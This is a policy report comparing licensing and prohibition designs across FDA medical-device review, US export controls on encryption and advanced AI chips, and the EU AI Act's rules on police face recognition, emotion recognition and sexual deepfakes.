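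The FDA can require a maker to run a further study after approval, which is a safeguard attached to a licence. Many of these studies run late. *Class I Recalls of Cardiovascular Devices Between 2013 and 2022*, published in 2024, examined heart devices that had the most serious kind of recall. Twenty-two of the devices that came through premarket approval had a required follow-up study, and makers had reported delays in 14 of these. None of the 510(k) devices was subject to postmarket surveillance. Every device in the sample had been recalled, so the figures may overstate how common delays are. But a maker can keep selling its device while the study runs late, and the FDA's strongest threat, withdrawing the approval, would also take the device away from patients who need it.

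Follow-up after approval matters because the studies before it are short. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) describes a study by Maryam Mooghali and colleagues of 193 high-risk therapeutic devices that the FDA approved between 2014 and 2023. By July 2025, 68 of them (35%) had a serious recall, typically 2.6 years after approval, while the main studies had typically followed patients for six to nine months. Most features known to the FDA before approval did not predict which devices would have a recall, with the possible exception of the quality of the main study. The most serious kind of recall affected 6% of devices tested against a simultaneous control group and 33% of those tested without a control group. Part of this difference may arise because controlled trials are hardest to run for the riskiest devices.

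When a fault appears, the FDA can order a maker to stop distributing a device and, after offering a hearing, to recall it. It has ordered a recall only four times since gaining the power in 1990, and not once since 1992, according to *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Makers carried out all 3,934 recalls between fiscal 2020 and 2024 voluntarily. They found the fault themselves in 3,788 cases, the FDA found it in 145, and in one case the FDA formally asked for a recall.

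The FDA's power to order a recall may work as a threat even when unused, because makers who know about it have good reason to start a recall themselves and keep control of it. This fits the theory of Henry and colleagues, in which the prospect of withdrawal changes a firm's behaviour before any order. But FDA officials told GAO auditors that they lacked the staff to close recalls on time and could not make companies follow the agency's advice on how to carry out a voluntary recall.

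The FDA can act slowly even when a firm plainly breaks the ban. In 2022 its inspectors found a company selling diagnostic devices that the agency had never approved. The FDA sent a warning letter that November and formally requested a recall the following August. The company began the recall that month, nine months after the warning.

### What the check is worth and what it costs

The review makes it easier to tell whether a device is being sold lawfully. A hospital can look up a scanner or diagnostic software in the FDA's public databases before buying it. An inspector who finds a product that needs clearance and has none has found a breach, without having to judge how well the product works. Glaeser and Shleifer found the same advantage in simple bans, but it disappears in borderline cases, where the inspector must first decide whether the product is a device at all.

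The review also produces some evidence before patients depend on a product. IMVARIA had to show how its software performed on 300 patients before selling it, whereas employers in New York could publish a poor bias audit and keep using the tool. But how much evidence the FDA gets depends on the review route, and nearly a quarter of the AI-enabled devices that Ren and colleagues studied had no clinical performance study.

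The drawback is the delay, which for Fibresolve was 562 days. The study of its two versions gives some idea of what patients lost. It included 124 patients with good-quality scans whom doctors had not been able to diagnose without surgery. The reported percentages imply that 32 of them had the disease and that version 1 recognised 17 of those. During that time, doctors could not use the tool to spare such patients a biopsy. But even version 2 wrongly flagged 12 of the 92 patients who did not have the disease, and before the review no outsider had confirmed that the error rate was this low.

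The public cost is easier to estimate. The device centre's $450 million budget for fiscal 2016, divided by the roughly 2,860 new devices a year that Dubin and colleagues counted, comes to about $157,000 per device. This overstates the cost of review, because the budget also pays for other work, such as monitoring devices already on sale. The estimate leaves out what makers spend on studies, which can be much more, especially for premarket approval.

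For AI, repeated delay may matter more than either sum. If each version needed a 130-day review, a company that improves its software every three months would have new versions ready faster than they could be reviewed. Change control plans remove that wait for the changes they cover, but the maker then judges its own results. The FDA has not yet decided how to handle products built on generative AI, whose outputs are harder to test in advance. In an August 2026 discussion paper, it asked how it should evaluate these products before sale and monitor them afterwards.

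## What do export controls show about licences, exceptions and evasion?

The FDA licenses devices for use in the United States, where its inspectors can visit the maker. US export controls also require a licence before certain sales, but the harm they guard against happens later and abroad, when a foreign army or intelligence service uses what it has bought. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the main rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These rules have used both designs. Around 2000, the US government replaced a near-prohibition on exporting encryption with a conditional permission, and since 2022 BIS has built up a prohibition on selling advanced AI chips to China.

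### The licensing sequence

Most American exports need no official approval. Under BIS's *General Prohibitions*, a part of the EAR, a person may export without a licence unless the regulations expressly require one. The EAR is therefore a general permission containing many default prohibitions. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* helps exporters find out whether one of them applies, for example when a California company wants to sell 100 servers containing AI chips to a cloud firm in Malaysia.

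1. Is the item covered? The EAR reach goods in the United States, American goods anywhere, and some foreign goods made with American technology. A Taiwanese company manufactures Nvidia's leading chips, but the EAR cover them.
2. Does the destination require a licence? The company looks up its servers on a list of sensitive goods and checks the category against the country. Advanced AI chips have needed a licence for China since 2022 and for Malaysia since 19 November 2026.
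3. Does the user or the use require one? Even an ordinary item may need a licence if the buyer is on the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of foreign organisations, or if the exporter knows that the item will help to build a missile.
4. Does a licence exception apply? These are published conditions, such as sending a replacement for a faulty part, under which a company may export without applying. The company judges for itself whether it meets them.
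5. How will officials decide? Under case-by-case review, they weigh the risks of each sale. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to.

BIS processed about 30,500 export licence applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025*. The FDA took more than twice as long to clear the later version of Fibresolve. But unlike a German house-builder whose plans meet the rules, an American exporter usually can't sue for approval, because Congress exempted most export licensing decisions from ordinary judicial review.

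The effect of a presumption of denial depends on the officials who apply it. BIS reports that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for sales to companies on the Entity List, most of them for the Chinese chipmaker SMIC and the telecoms company Huawei. From April to December 2025, under President Trump, BIS granted 16. These counts can't be read as approval rates, since firms that expect a refusal stop applying, but they show that the share of sales exempted from a ban can change greatly while its wording stays the same.

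BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single firm by sending it an "is-informed" letter. The requirement covers sales of a particular item, or sales to a particular buyer, because of a risk that BIS has identified. It takes effect at once, without public consultation. Nvidia received such a letter for its A100 and H100 chips in August 2022, six weeks before BIS adopted a general rule. In June 2026 Commerce used the same kind of letter for two AI models, a step that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls novel.

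An is-informed letter works much like stop power because it makes a lawful sale unlawful immediately. It lets BIS leave a market open and still act when a danger appears. But a rival with an equally capable product may keep selling until it gets its own letter, and outsiders may never learn that either letter exists.

### Encryption: from near-prohibition to exception

In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition. Companies could usually export mass-market programs only if the secret keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion keys. Netscape, the leading browser company, offered a weaker version of its browser abroad than at home. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found a 40-bit key in eight days, using the idle time of about 120 workstations.

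In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. For two years firms could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for officials to obtain a user's key. Few customers wanted key recovery. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

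Foreigners could get strong encryption despite US export controls. Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries in 1999. The controls exempted printed books, so supporters of PGP, a free American encryption program, published its source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer.

In January 2000 the US Commerce Department replaced most licensing of encryption exports with an exception. A firm could sell encryption of any strength to private customers in almost every country after one technical review of the product. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since relaxed the conditions further, and they now vary by product.

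- For most ordinary products, the maker classifies the product itself, and in many cases sends BIS a yearly list.
- For more sensitive ones, such as certain components, the maker asks BIS to classify the product and may sell it widely after 30 days.
- For the most sensitive, such as high-capacity network equipment, the maker must also report its sales twice a year and obtain a licence for many foreign government customers.

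The government kept its embargoes and could still examine sensitive designs before they spread. The National Security Agency receives copies of the filings. In return for this broader view of the market, the government gave up its power to refuse most individual sales, its limits on key length and its plan to obtain users' keys. It also stopped learning who most of the buyers were.

Some conditions still depended on firms' honesty. In 2014 Wind River Systems, a subsidiary of Intel, paid a $750,000 penalty for exporting encryption software without the licences it needed, including to government customers in China and Russia. BIS found out because the company reported itself.

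In the small model, permission protects better than a ban only if its safeguards remove enough of the harm. If the harm is that foreign governments can hide their messages from American intelligence, the encryption safeguards remove almost none of it, because a report to BIS doesn't make a code easier to break. The argument for the reform was that banks and online shops needed strong encryption, American companies were losing sales, and the ban was preventing little. The ban was still weakening security in 2015, when researchers found that attackers could force many websites and browsers to fall back on "export-grade" keys left over from the 1990s.

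### Chip thresholds and chips designed to fit under them

On 7 October 2022 BIS began to require a licence for selling a chip to China if it exceeded thresholds for both processing performance and the speed of its links to other chips. Processing performance is roughly the number of calculations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value. The threshold was 4,800. Nvidia's A100 does 624 trillion 8-bit calculations a second, so it scores 624 × 8 = 4,992. The threshold for links was 600 gigabytes per second. Slow links make it harder to train a large model, which requires many chips working together.

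Nvidia designed two chips for the Chinese market with links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. They were lawful for about a year. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and lowered the performance threshold for some chips to 2,400. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, it also created an exception for certain chips just below the strictest limit, which requires the exporter to notify BIS before shipping. Nvidia then introduced the H20, which scores 2,368.

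| Nvidia chip | Processing performance | Link speed (GB/s) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Free until October 2023 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Free until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Free until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | Licence needed; case-by-case review since January 2026 |

The H800 matched the processing performance of Nvidia's best chip of the time, yet it could reach China lawfully. Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards helps explain why. A numerical threshold is easy to apply, and companies can see exactly what to build to stay within it. A standard such as "no chips useful for training advanced AI" would have been harder to design around, but neither Nvidia nor customs officers could have applied it with confidence.

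In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence or an exception for advanced chips almost everywhere. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that buyers that accepted security measures would have had easier access to large quantities of chips. The rule was a ban with safeguards attached to its exceptions, the form that does best in the small model if firms comply. It would also have covered the data centres in Southeast Asia that BIS now worries about. Industry and allied governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

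### Two reversals and their conditions

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that its H20 chip now needed an export licence. BIS lists this restriction among its achievements for the year. By July officials had assured Nvidia that they would grant licences, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. The payment would raise money but would not reduce the security risk that had justified the restriction.

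In January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, which has more than six times the processing performance of the H20, and for similar chips. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the exporter must certify that US supply is sufficient, an independent American laboratory must test the chips, and customers and remote users must be checked. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a vendor's summary, also lists a 25% tariff and a cap that limits the volume of a chip sold to China to half the volume sold in the United States.

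American officials can verify some of these conditions at home. They can confirm that a US laboratory tested the chips, collect the tariff when the chips pass through customs, and check the volume cap against Nvidia's sales records, which BIS can demand. The conditions that bear most directly on the security risk are the hardest to verify, because they apply once the chips are in China. American officials can inspect a Chinese buyer only with the Chinese government's agreement, and during a visit they can establish where a chip is more easily than what it has been computing, or for whom.

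### Remote access

A Chinese laboratory could use a chip without importing it by renting computing power from a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore, which earlier rules didn't fully cover. By January 2026 the House of Representatives had voted 369–22 to bring such rentals under export control, according to Introl.

BIS closed much of the gap by regulation because, it said, companies could otherwise use data centres in third countries to circumvent the existing controls (BIS, 2026). Since 19 November 2026, an exporter has needed a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined processing performance of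 12 million, or about 760 H200 chips. Linked data centres count together. Converting a data centre from a permitted use to a restricted one also requires a licence.

The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to qualifying American-owned buyers, whose purchases the exporter must report. BIS can therefore now review a sale there even if the exporter does not suspect a Chinese customer. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

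When BIS stopped enforcing the abandoned Diffusion Rule, some firms may have concluded that they could sell chips freely to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. On 31 May 2026 BIS (2026) issued guidance that these sales had needed a licence all along, because the requirement predated the rule. The guidance did not require otherwise compliant data centres to shut down chips they already had. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier data centre deals "contestable". The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, concluded in *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) that firms may have sold an "untold number" of chips this way for over a year. Unlike smugglers, sellers who misread the rules had no reason to hide their sales, so a clear statement from BIS in May 2025 might have prevented many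 of them.

### How many chips got through

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They worked from press investigations, reported deals and resale listings. The range is wide because sellers exaggerate, two reports may describe the same shipment, and the most careful smugglers leave no trace.

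In July 2025, the *Financial Times* concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. If each chip cost between $30,000 and $60,000, that is roughly 17,000 to 33,000 chips, or 67,000 to 133,000 over a year at the same pace. The two estimates are compatible, but both depend on deals that somebody was willing to talk about.

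Recent prosecutions suggest that the low end is too low. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to illegally export $2.5 billion of the company's servers to China. At $300,000 for a server with eight chips, that would be about 67,000 chips. In November a Chinese national faced charges over 917 smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

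### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware subject to the China controls, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia*. US officials suspect Megaspeed of helping to move Nvidia's best chips to China, but no court has found that it did.

Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it requested Nvidia's records of sales to the company, and in June federal agents visited Megaspeed's site in Singapore and interviewed one of its executives. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. These dates come from a joint statement by the two departments, reported in The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026).

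In November 2025 Megaspeed brought about $787 million worth of Nvidia's GB300 chips, at least 17,544 of them, into Malaysia, though Nvidia says it had stopped all sales to the company that June. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg found the shipments in Malaysia's trade records. Bloomberg also found that Nvidia had given US officials a count of chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners that was 50,000 too low. Nvidia told Washington that it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they held no Megaspeed hardware.

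Until late November 2026 Megaspeed was not on the Entity List. According to *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026), four departments had wanted it there for months, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent remarked that "commerce has the pen". The decision came after a scandal over a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive drew public attention to the case. On 23 November BIS filed a rule that lists Megaspeed and six companies it treats as affiliates, with a presumption of denial for everything the EAR cover. BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not allege that any had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026).

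This low burden of proof is an advantage of a licensing regime, because BIS can cut off a suspect buyer without proving a crime. In Megaspeed's case, though, 17 months passed between the agents' visit and the listing. By early December prosecutors had subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, and the criminal investigation was still open.

### What the regulator could see

| | Encryption under licences, 1990s | Encryption under the exception, since 2000 | AI chips, since 2022 |
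|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Those that firms applied to export | Most commercial products, through reviews and lists | Nearly all, since few companies make them |
| Buyers | The buyers in licence applications | Few, mainly buyers of sensitive products | The buyers in licence applications, but few customers of overseas data centres |
| Use after delivery | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | What an inspector finds on a visit |

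The encryption exception gave the government limited information about a whole industry, while the chip controls give it more detail about a small number of sales. Under both, the government learns little about what happens after delivery. This mattered less for encryption because the government had stopped trying to limit who used it.

For chips, BIS relies mainly on end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that goods are where they should be. It completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, or about one for every 17 licence applications. Only 54 took place before shipment. The checks covered every kind of controlled item. The year's 65 convictions also covered a wide range of items, including firearms, aircraft parts and drones for drug smugglers.

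BIS had fewer than 600 employees in 2024, and about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad. Those officers carry out 88% of the checks, or roughly 135 a year each if their number hasn't changed. BIS reports a "major ramp-up" in enforcement staff in 2026 but gives no total. Penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. In February 2026 the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million, the legal maximum, for unlicensed exports to a company on the Entity List.

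Even the maximum civil penalty, which can reach twice the value of the sale, may not deter a smuggler. By Becker's condition, a reseller whose profit is half the sale price would be deterred only if they expected at least a 25% chance of paying it. Prison terms of up to 20 years add to the threat, but mainly for people American courts can reach.

### Poor design or thin enforcement?

Chinese companies got American computing power in three ways: by buying chips designed to fall under the export thresholds, renting chips abroad and buying smuggled ones. Only smuggling clearly broke the law, and it may not have been the largest source. The research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that Nvidia would sell more than a million H20s in China in 2024. Each H20 has a processing performance of 2,368, so a million have about 2.4 billion in total. The median estimate of smuggled chips is 140,000, which would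 have a total of about 2.2 billion if all were as powerful as an H100. This rough comparison suggests that stopping all smuggling would have cut this computing power by only about half, even before counting rented chips.

If the lawful half was a failure, it was a failure of design. Some officials wanted Nvidia to keep selling weaker chips in China, because the revenue pays for research and buyers there would otherwise turn to Chinese rivals. The gap for remote access is harder to defend, since a rented H200 is as powerful as an imported one.

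Smuggling looks more like a problem of enforcement, and the design of the controls makes enforcement difficult. A chip is the same whether its owner is lawful or not, and until November 2026 most buyers in Southeast Asia needed no licence. An inspector in Malaysia therefore had to find the forbidden sales among a much larger number of permitted ones. The same problem arises in Glaeser and Shleifer's example of Sunday liquor shops once some customers are exempt from the ban. The new licence requirement for the five countries should make the inspector's task easier, because a shipment without a licence will now be suspicious unless the buyer is American-owned.

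Some of the weakness came from policy decisions that more inspectors would not have changed. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to any company at least half owned by restricted companies, which would have made the restrictions harder to evade through a new subsidiary. It suspended the rule that autumn as part of a trade truce with China. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) found no additions to the Entity List in the first half of 2026. When a ban depends on licences and lists, the executive can easily trade protection for something else it wants without asking Congress.

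### Did the controls slow Chinese laboratories?

Supporters of the controls argue that a ban can still work even if some chips are smuggled past it. Smuggled chips cost more, arrive late and come without the maker's support, and few smugglers can deliver the tens of thousands of identical chips that a large training run needs. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Introl reads the data as showing that the controls widened the gap in computing power between the United States and China.

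Critics reply that less computing power has not meant proportionately worse models. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a reasoning model that came close to the best American one, released about four months earlier. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure that May. He said they had cut his company's share of the Chinese market from nearly 95% to 50% and pushed China to develop its own chips.

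DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence against a ban than it seems. The laboratory trained the underlying model on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule, so the result shows what a Chinese laboratory could do with chips the ban didn't cover. Huang's argument is about a longer period. Controls could slow Chinese laboratories for several years and still leave China with a stronger chip industry, and four years of data aren't enough to tell whether the delay is worth it.

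The remote-access rule may be a better test. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until February 2027 to obtain a licence, so any effect on new Chinese models will take time to appear. If Chinese laboratories then fall further behind, that would suggest that, by leaving rented chips largely uncontrolled for four years, BIS lost much of the delay the controls could have caused. If they keep pace, the result will be harder to interpret, because smuggled or Chinese-made chips may have replaced the rented ones.

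## How does the EU AI Act use both designs?

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies both designs to police use of facial recognition. It prohibits police from using the software to identify people in a live crowd, with three exceptions, but allows them to use it on recordings, with safeguards.

The Act sorts AI systems by risk and has separate duties for general-purpose models. Article 5 bans a short list of practices. The high-risk group includes software for hiring, credit scoring and most police face recognition. Firms may sell and use these systems if they carry out safeguards such as risk management, accuracy testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Some other systems, such as chatbots, need only a disclosure, and the Act sets no requirements for most systems.

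The first version of Article 5 contained eight bans, more than the Commission had originally proposed, according to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). They cover harmful manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people, social scoring, predicting crimes from personality alone, scraping faces to build recognition databases, inferring emotions at work or in education, using biometric data to sort people by race or religion, and live face recognition by police. The scraping ban targets the method Clearview used to build its database. It has no listed exceptions. However, databases that existed before the ban and have stopped growing through such scraping fall only under data protection law, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). These guidelines, issued two days after the bans took effect, are the most detailed official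 interpretation of Article 5, but only the Court of Justice can give a binding one.

### The same cameras under two rules

Both face-recognition rules concern "remote biometric identification", which means identifying people without their active involvement by comparing their features with a database. A passport gate doesn't count, because it only checks whether a traveller matches her own passport.

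| | Live search (Article 5) | Search of recordings (Article 26(10)) |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted purposes | Finding missing persons and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; finding suspects in 16 categories of serious crime | Any search linked to a criminal offence, criminal proceedings, the threat of an offence or a specific missing person |
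| National law | Required | Not required by the Act |
| Authorisation | From a court or independent authority before each use; in an emergency, police may start and apply within 24 hours | Only in searches for a suspect or convicted person, in advance or within 48 hours; none for the first identification of a suspect |
| Impact assessment | Before first use | Before first use |
| Registration | In an EU database, or soon afterwards in an emergency | In an EU database |
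| Reporting | Notice of each use to two regulators; yearly national and EU reports | An entry in the police file; a yearly report, which may combine several uses |
| Maximum fine | €35 million, or 7% of a firm's worldwide turnover if higher | €15 million, or 3% of a firm's worldwide turnover if higher |
| In force | 2 February 2025 | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2030 for older police systems |

The European Commission's *Recital 35* calls for an "express and specific" authorisation of each use of live search. The 24-hour limit comes from Article 5, in the version published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the rules for searching recordings. The fines may have little effect on a police force, because each member state decides whether regulators may fine its public bodies.

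The two columns differ in how long police wait before searching the footage. The European Commission considers a delay significant at least once the person has probably left the place where the camera filmed him. Checking concertgoers as they enter is therefore a live search, while running the software on the footage after the concert because of an incident is not. The Act counts searches after short delays as live so that police can't escape the ban by waiting a moment. But most passengers leave a busy railway station within half an hour, so police there could lawfully avoid the ban by waiting that long, then using the same cameras, software and list of faces.

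### One missing girl, two searches

Suppose a 15-year-old girl doesn't come home on a Friday evening. Her messages show that an adult asked her to take a train to the capital, and the police suspect abduction. They want to run live face recognition at the capital's central station until Saturday night and to search the station's recordings from Friday afternoon.

The live search goes through these steps.

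1. The police check whether their country has a law that allows live searches for missing persons or abduction victims. If it doesn't, they may not use the software, although officers can still watch the screens.
2. They check that they have assessed the system's effects on fundamental rights and registered it. In an emergency they can register it afterwards.
3. They ask a judge to authorise the search, stating the area and the period. The European Commission says that the area should not normally cover a whole city. In an emergency they can start at once and apply within 24 hours.
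4. The software compares everyone who passes the cameras with the girl's photograph. If it reports a match, an officer has to check, because police may not take a decision that harms someone on the software's output alone.
5. The police notify the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the AI Act. If the judge refuses the request, they must stop immediately and delete the data.

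Searching recorded footage is much simpler. The authorisation requirement in Article 26(10) mentions only people suspected or convicted of an offence. Later, the paragraph includes missing persons in a list of links that keep a search from being "untargeted". The police can therefore search Friday's recordings for the girl without asking a judge, unless national law is stricter. They record the search in her file and include it in a yearly report.

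If the recordings show her leaving with a man, the police may use the software without authorisation to identify him, as long as they rely on verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. Once he is a suspect, they need authorisation to trace him through other stations' recordings and must request it within 48 hours.

The two searches may scan the same number of innocent travellers. The Act treats the live search more strictly partly because police can act on a match immediately, with little time to correct a mistake, and partly because constant live scanning could discourage people from joining a protest. These reasons are weaker when police are looking for one child for one day, but the ban applies to that search too.

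The police might not need an exception. In some member states, searching for a vulnerable person is an administrative task when nobody suspects a crime. The European Commission concludes that such a search has no law enforcement purpose, so the ban doesn't cover it and the GDPR applies instead. If the girl had walked out of a care home after an argument, the same live search could fall outside the ban because of how her country classifies police work.

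### Inferring emotions at work and in school

Article 5 also bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include this ban, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. One reason for the ban, given in the Act's preamble, is "serious concerns" about the science, since people show emotions differently across cultures and situations. Another is that workers and students are in a weak position to refuse.

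The European Commission reads the exceptions strictly. "Medical" covers therapeutic uses of approved medical devices, so an employer may not use software to look for burnout or depression among its staff. "Safety" means protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud. An employer may monitor stress in workers who handle dangerous chemicals, but may not use the results to judge their performance. Fatigue is a physical state, so the ban does not cover a system that warns a tired pilot.

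The Commission reads the ban narrowly, as it does the exceptions. It limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a voice, a face or a way of typing, so software that judges an employee's mood from the words in her emails is not covered. The Commission argues that the Act's bans in general should be interpreted narrowly because breaking them brings the highest fines.

The ban in Article 5 mentions only emotions, while the Act's definition of emotion recognition systems also covers intentions. The Commission thinks the ban covers both, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* interprets the ban as narrower than the definition. If an employer used software that predicts from facial expressions which workers intend to resign, this would be unlawful on the Commission's reading but might not be on a narrower one.

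The Act also applies two rules to the same technology in call centres. It prohibits using software to rate how angry an employee sounds on a call. Rating the customer's anger on the same call is a high-risk use, which the Act allows with safeguards. The employer must keep the two uses separate, and an inspector would need access to the software's settings to check this.

Employers decide whether the medical and safety exceptions apply to them, without prior approval. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests obtaining a written expert opinion first and says that employers should collect no more data than strictly necessary. The guidelines are not binding, so an employer that ignores this advice has not necessarily broken the law.

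### Do the exceptions legitimise live face recognition?

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a complete ban on live biometric surveillance in public. Its deal with EU governments that December did not keep the complete ban, according to Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light*. Ella Jakubowska of the digital rights network EDRi objected that the EU had, for the first time, taken steps to legalise live public face recognition across the bloc.

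Critics object that a detailed exception can encourage a practice more than saying nothing about it would, and that the Act and the Commission's guidelines amount to an instruction manual for live face recognition. A government that had never authorised the technology now has a list of acceptable purposes, a list of offences and a procedure, which it can copy into national law and present as European policy. The 135-page guidelines add worked examples, such as police looking for a man with a knife in a park or following a terrorist from a Christmas market through the cameras of several railway stations.

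Article 5 bans police use of live biometric identification systems but not their sale. A city that installs cameras and software to find abducted children can later use them for another purpose with almost no technical work. Only the law would prevent this, and a future legislature can change it.

One reply is that the exceptions don't themselves authorise live searches. The European Commission says that they are not a legal basis for such searches, and that police in a country without its own law may not carry them out. A government can permit all, some or none of the three purposes, and if it does nothing, the ban remains complete. But the objection assumes that governments will be tempted to permit these searches, and the text of Article 5 can't refute that political claim.

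Another reply is that the ban removes every use that is not on the list. Police may not use live recognition to find a shoplifter. Nor may they scan a festival crowd for anyone with an outstanding warrant, even for drug trafficking, which is a listed crime. They may look for one wanted trafficker if they have a reason to think he will be there. Before the Act, the EU's police data directive let member states authorise the use of biometric data where strictly necessary, with suitable safeguards. It had no closed list of crimes, so a government could have tried to justify searching for shoplifters.

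The two sides disagree partly because they use different baselines. The exceptions weaken the ban Parliament wanted, but they are stricter than the law that existed before. Whether they increase surveillance depends on how many governments pass a law allowing live searches because they could use the Act as a model. The yearly reports on live searches should eventually show how often police use the exceptions, but not how often police would have searched without the Act.

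Hungary soon exposed a weakness in the second reply. In March 2025 its parliament passed a law that allowed a ban on the Budapest Pride march and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended. Attending a banned march is a petty offence, far less serious than the crimes on the Act's list, and digital rights groups argued that the law violated Article 5. Article 5 would prohibit police from identifying marchers as they walked past, but not from photographing the crowd and searching the pictures a week later. The Act's safeguards for searching recordings were not yet in force.

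### New bans with safeguards inside them

The AI part of the Digital Omnibus became law in July 2026. It added two bans to Article 5, and these took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They cover AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the spread of "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, as a reason for the bans.

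For a company whose app is intended to make such images, these are ordinary bans. For general image generators, they work more like a permission with safeguards, although the provision appears under the heading of prohibited practices. Selling such a system is unlawful only if it foreseeably and repeatedly produces the forbidden material without significant technical changes, and lacks "reasonable and adequate" protections. The regulation's preamble lists possible protections, including cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse and filtering its output.

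The duty therefore has the "no X unless C" form described earlier. Here C is a standard, so an inspector must judge how well the protections work, but breaches carry the highest fines in the Act. The duty also took effect on 2 December 2026, a year before most of the high-risk duties.

Users break the bans only if they intend to make the forbidden material. Police may generate abuse material for an investigation where national law allows it, and testers may try to make a model produce it to check the model's protections.

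### Bans first, safeguards later

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as face recognition, hiring and credit scoring. A week before then, the omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in products such as medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. The EU said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that keeping the original dates would have raised firms' costs too much.

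Developers and users of high-risk systems for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply if the system was on the market before the new date and its design hasn't changed significantly. Systems for private firms that meet the same conditions have no final deadline. If a single copy of a product was lawfully on sale before December 2027, the developer can keep selling identical copies without carrying out the high-risk duties. The employer in Lyon that rejects applicants by software could therefore use an old, unchanged product indefinitely without meeting those duties, although the GDPR would still apply. Few developers leave software unchanged for long, but the rule gives them a reason to avoid significant redesigns.

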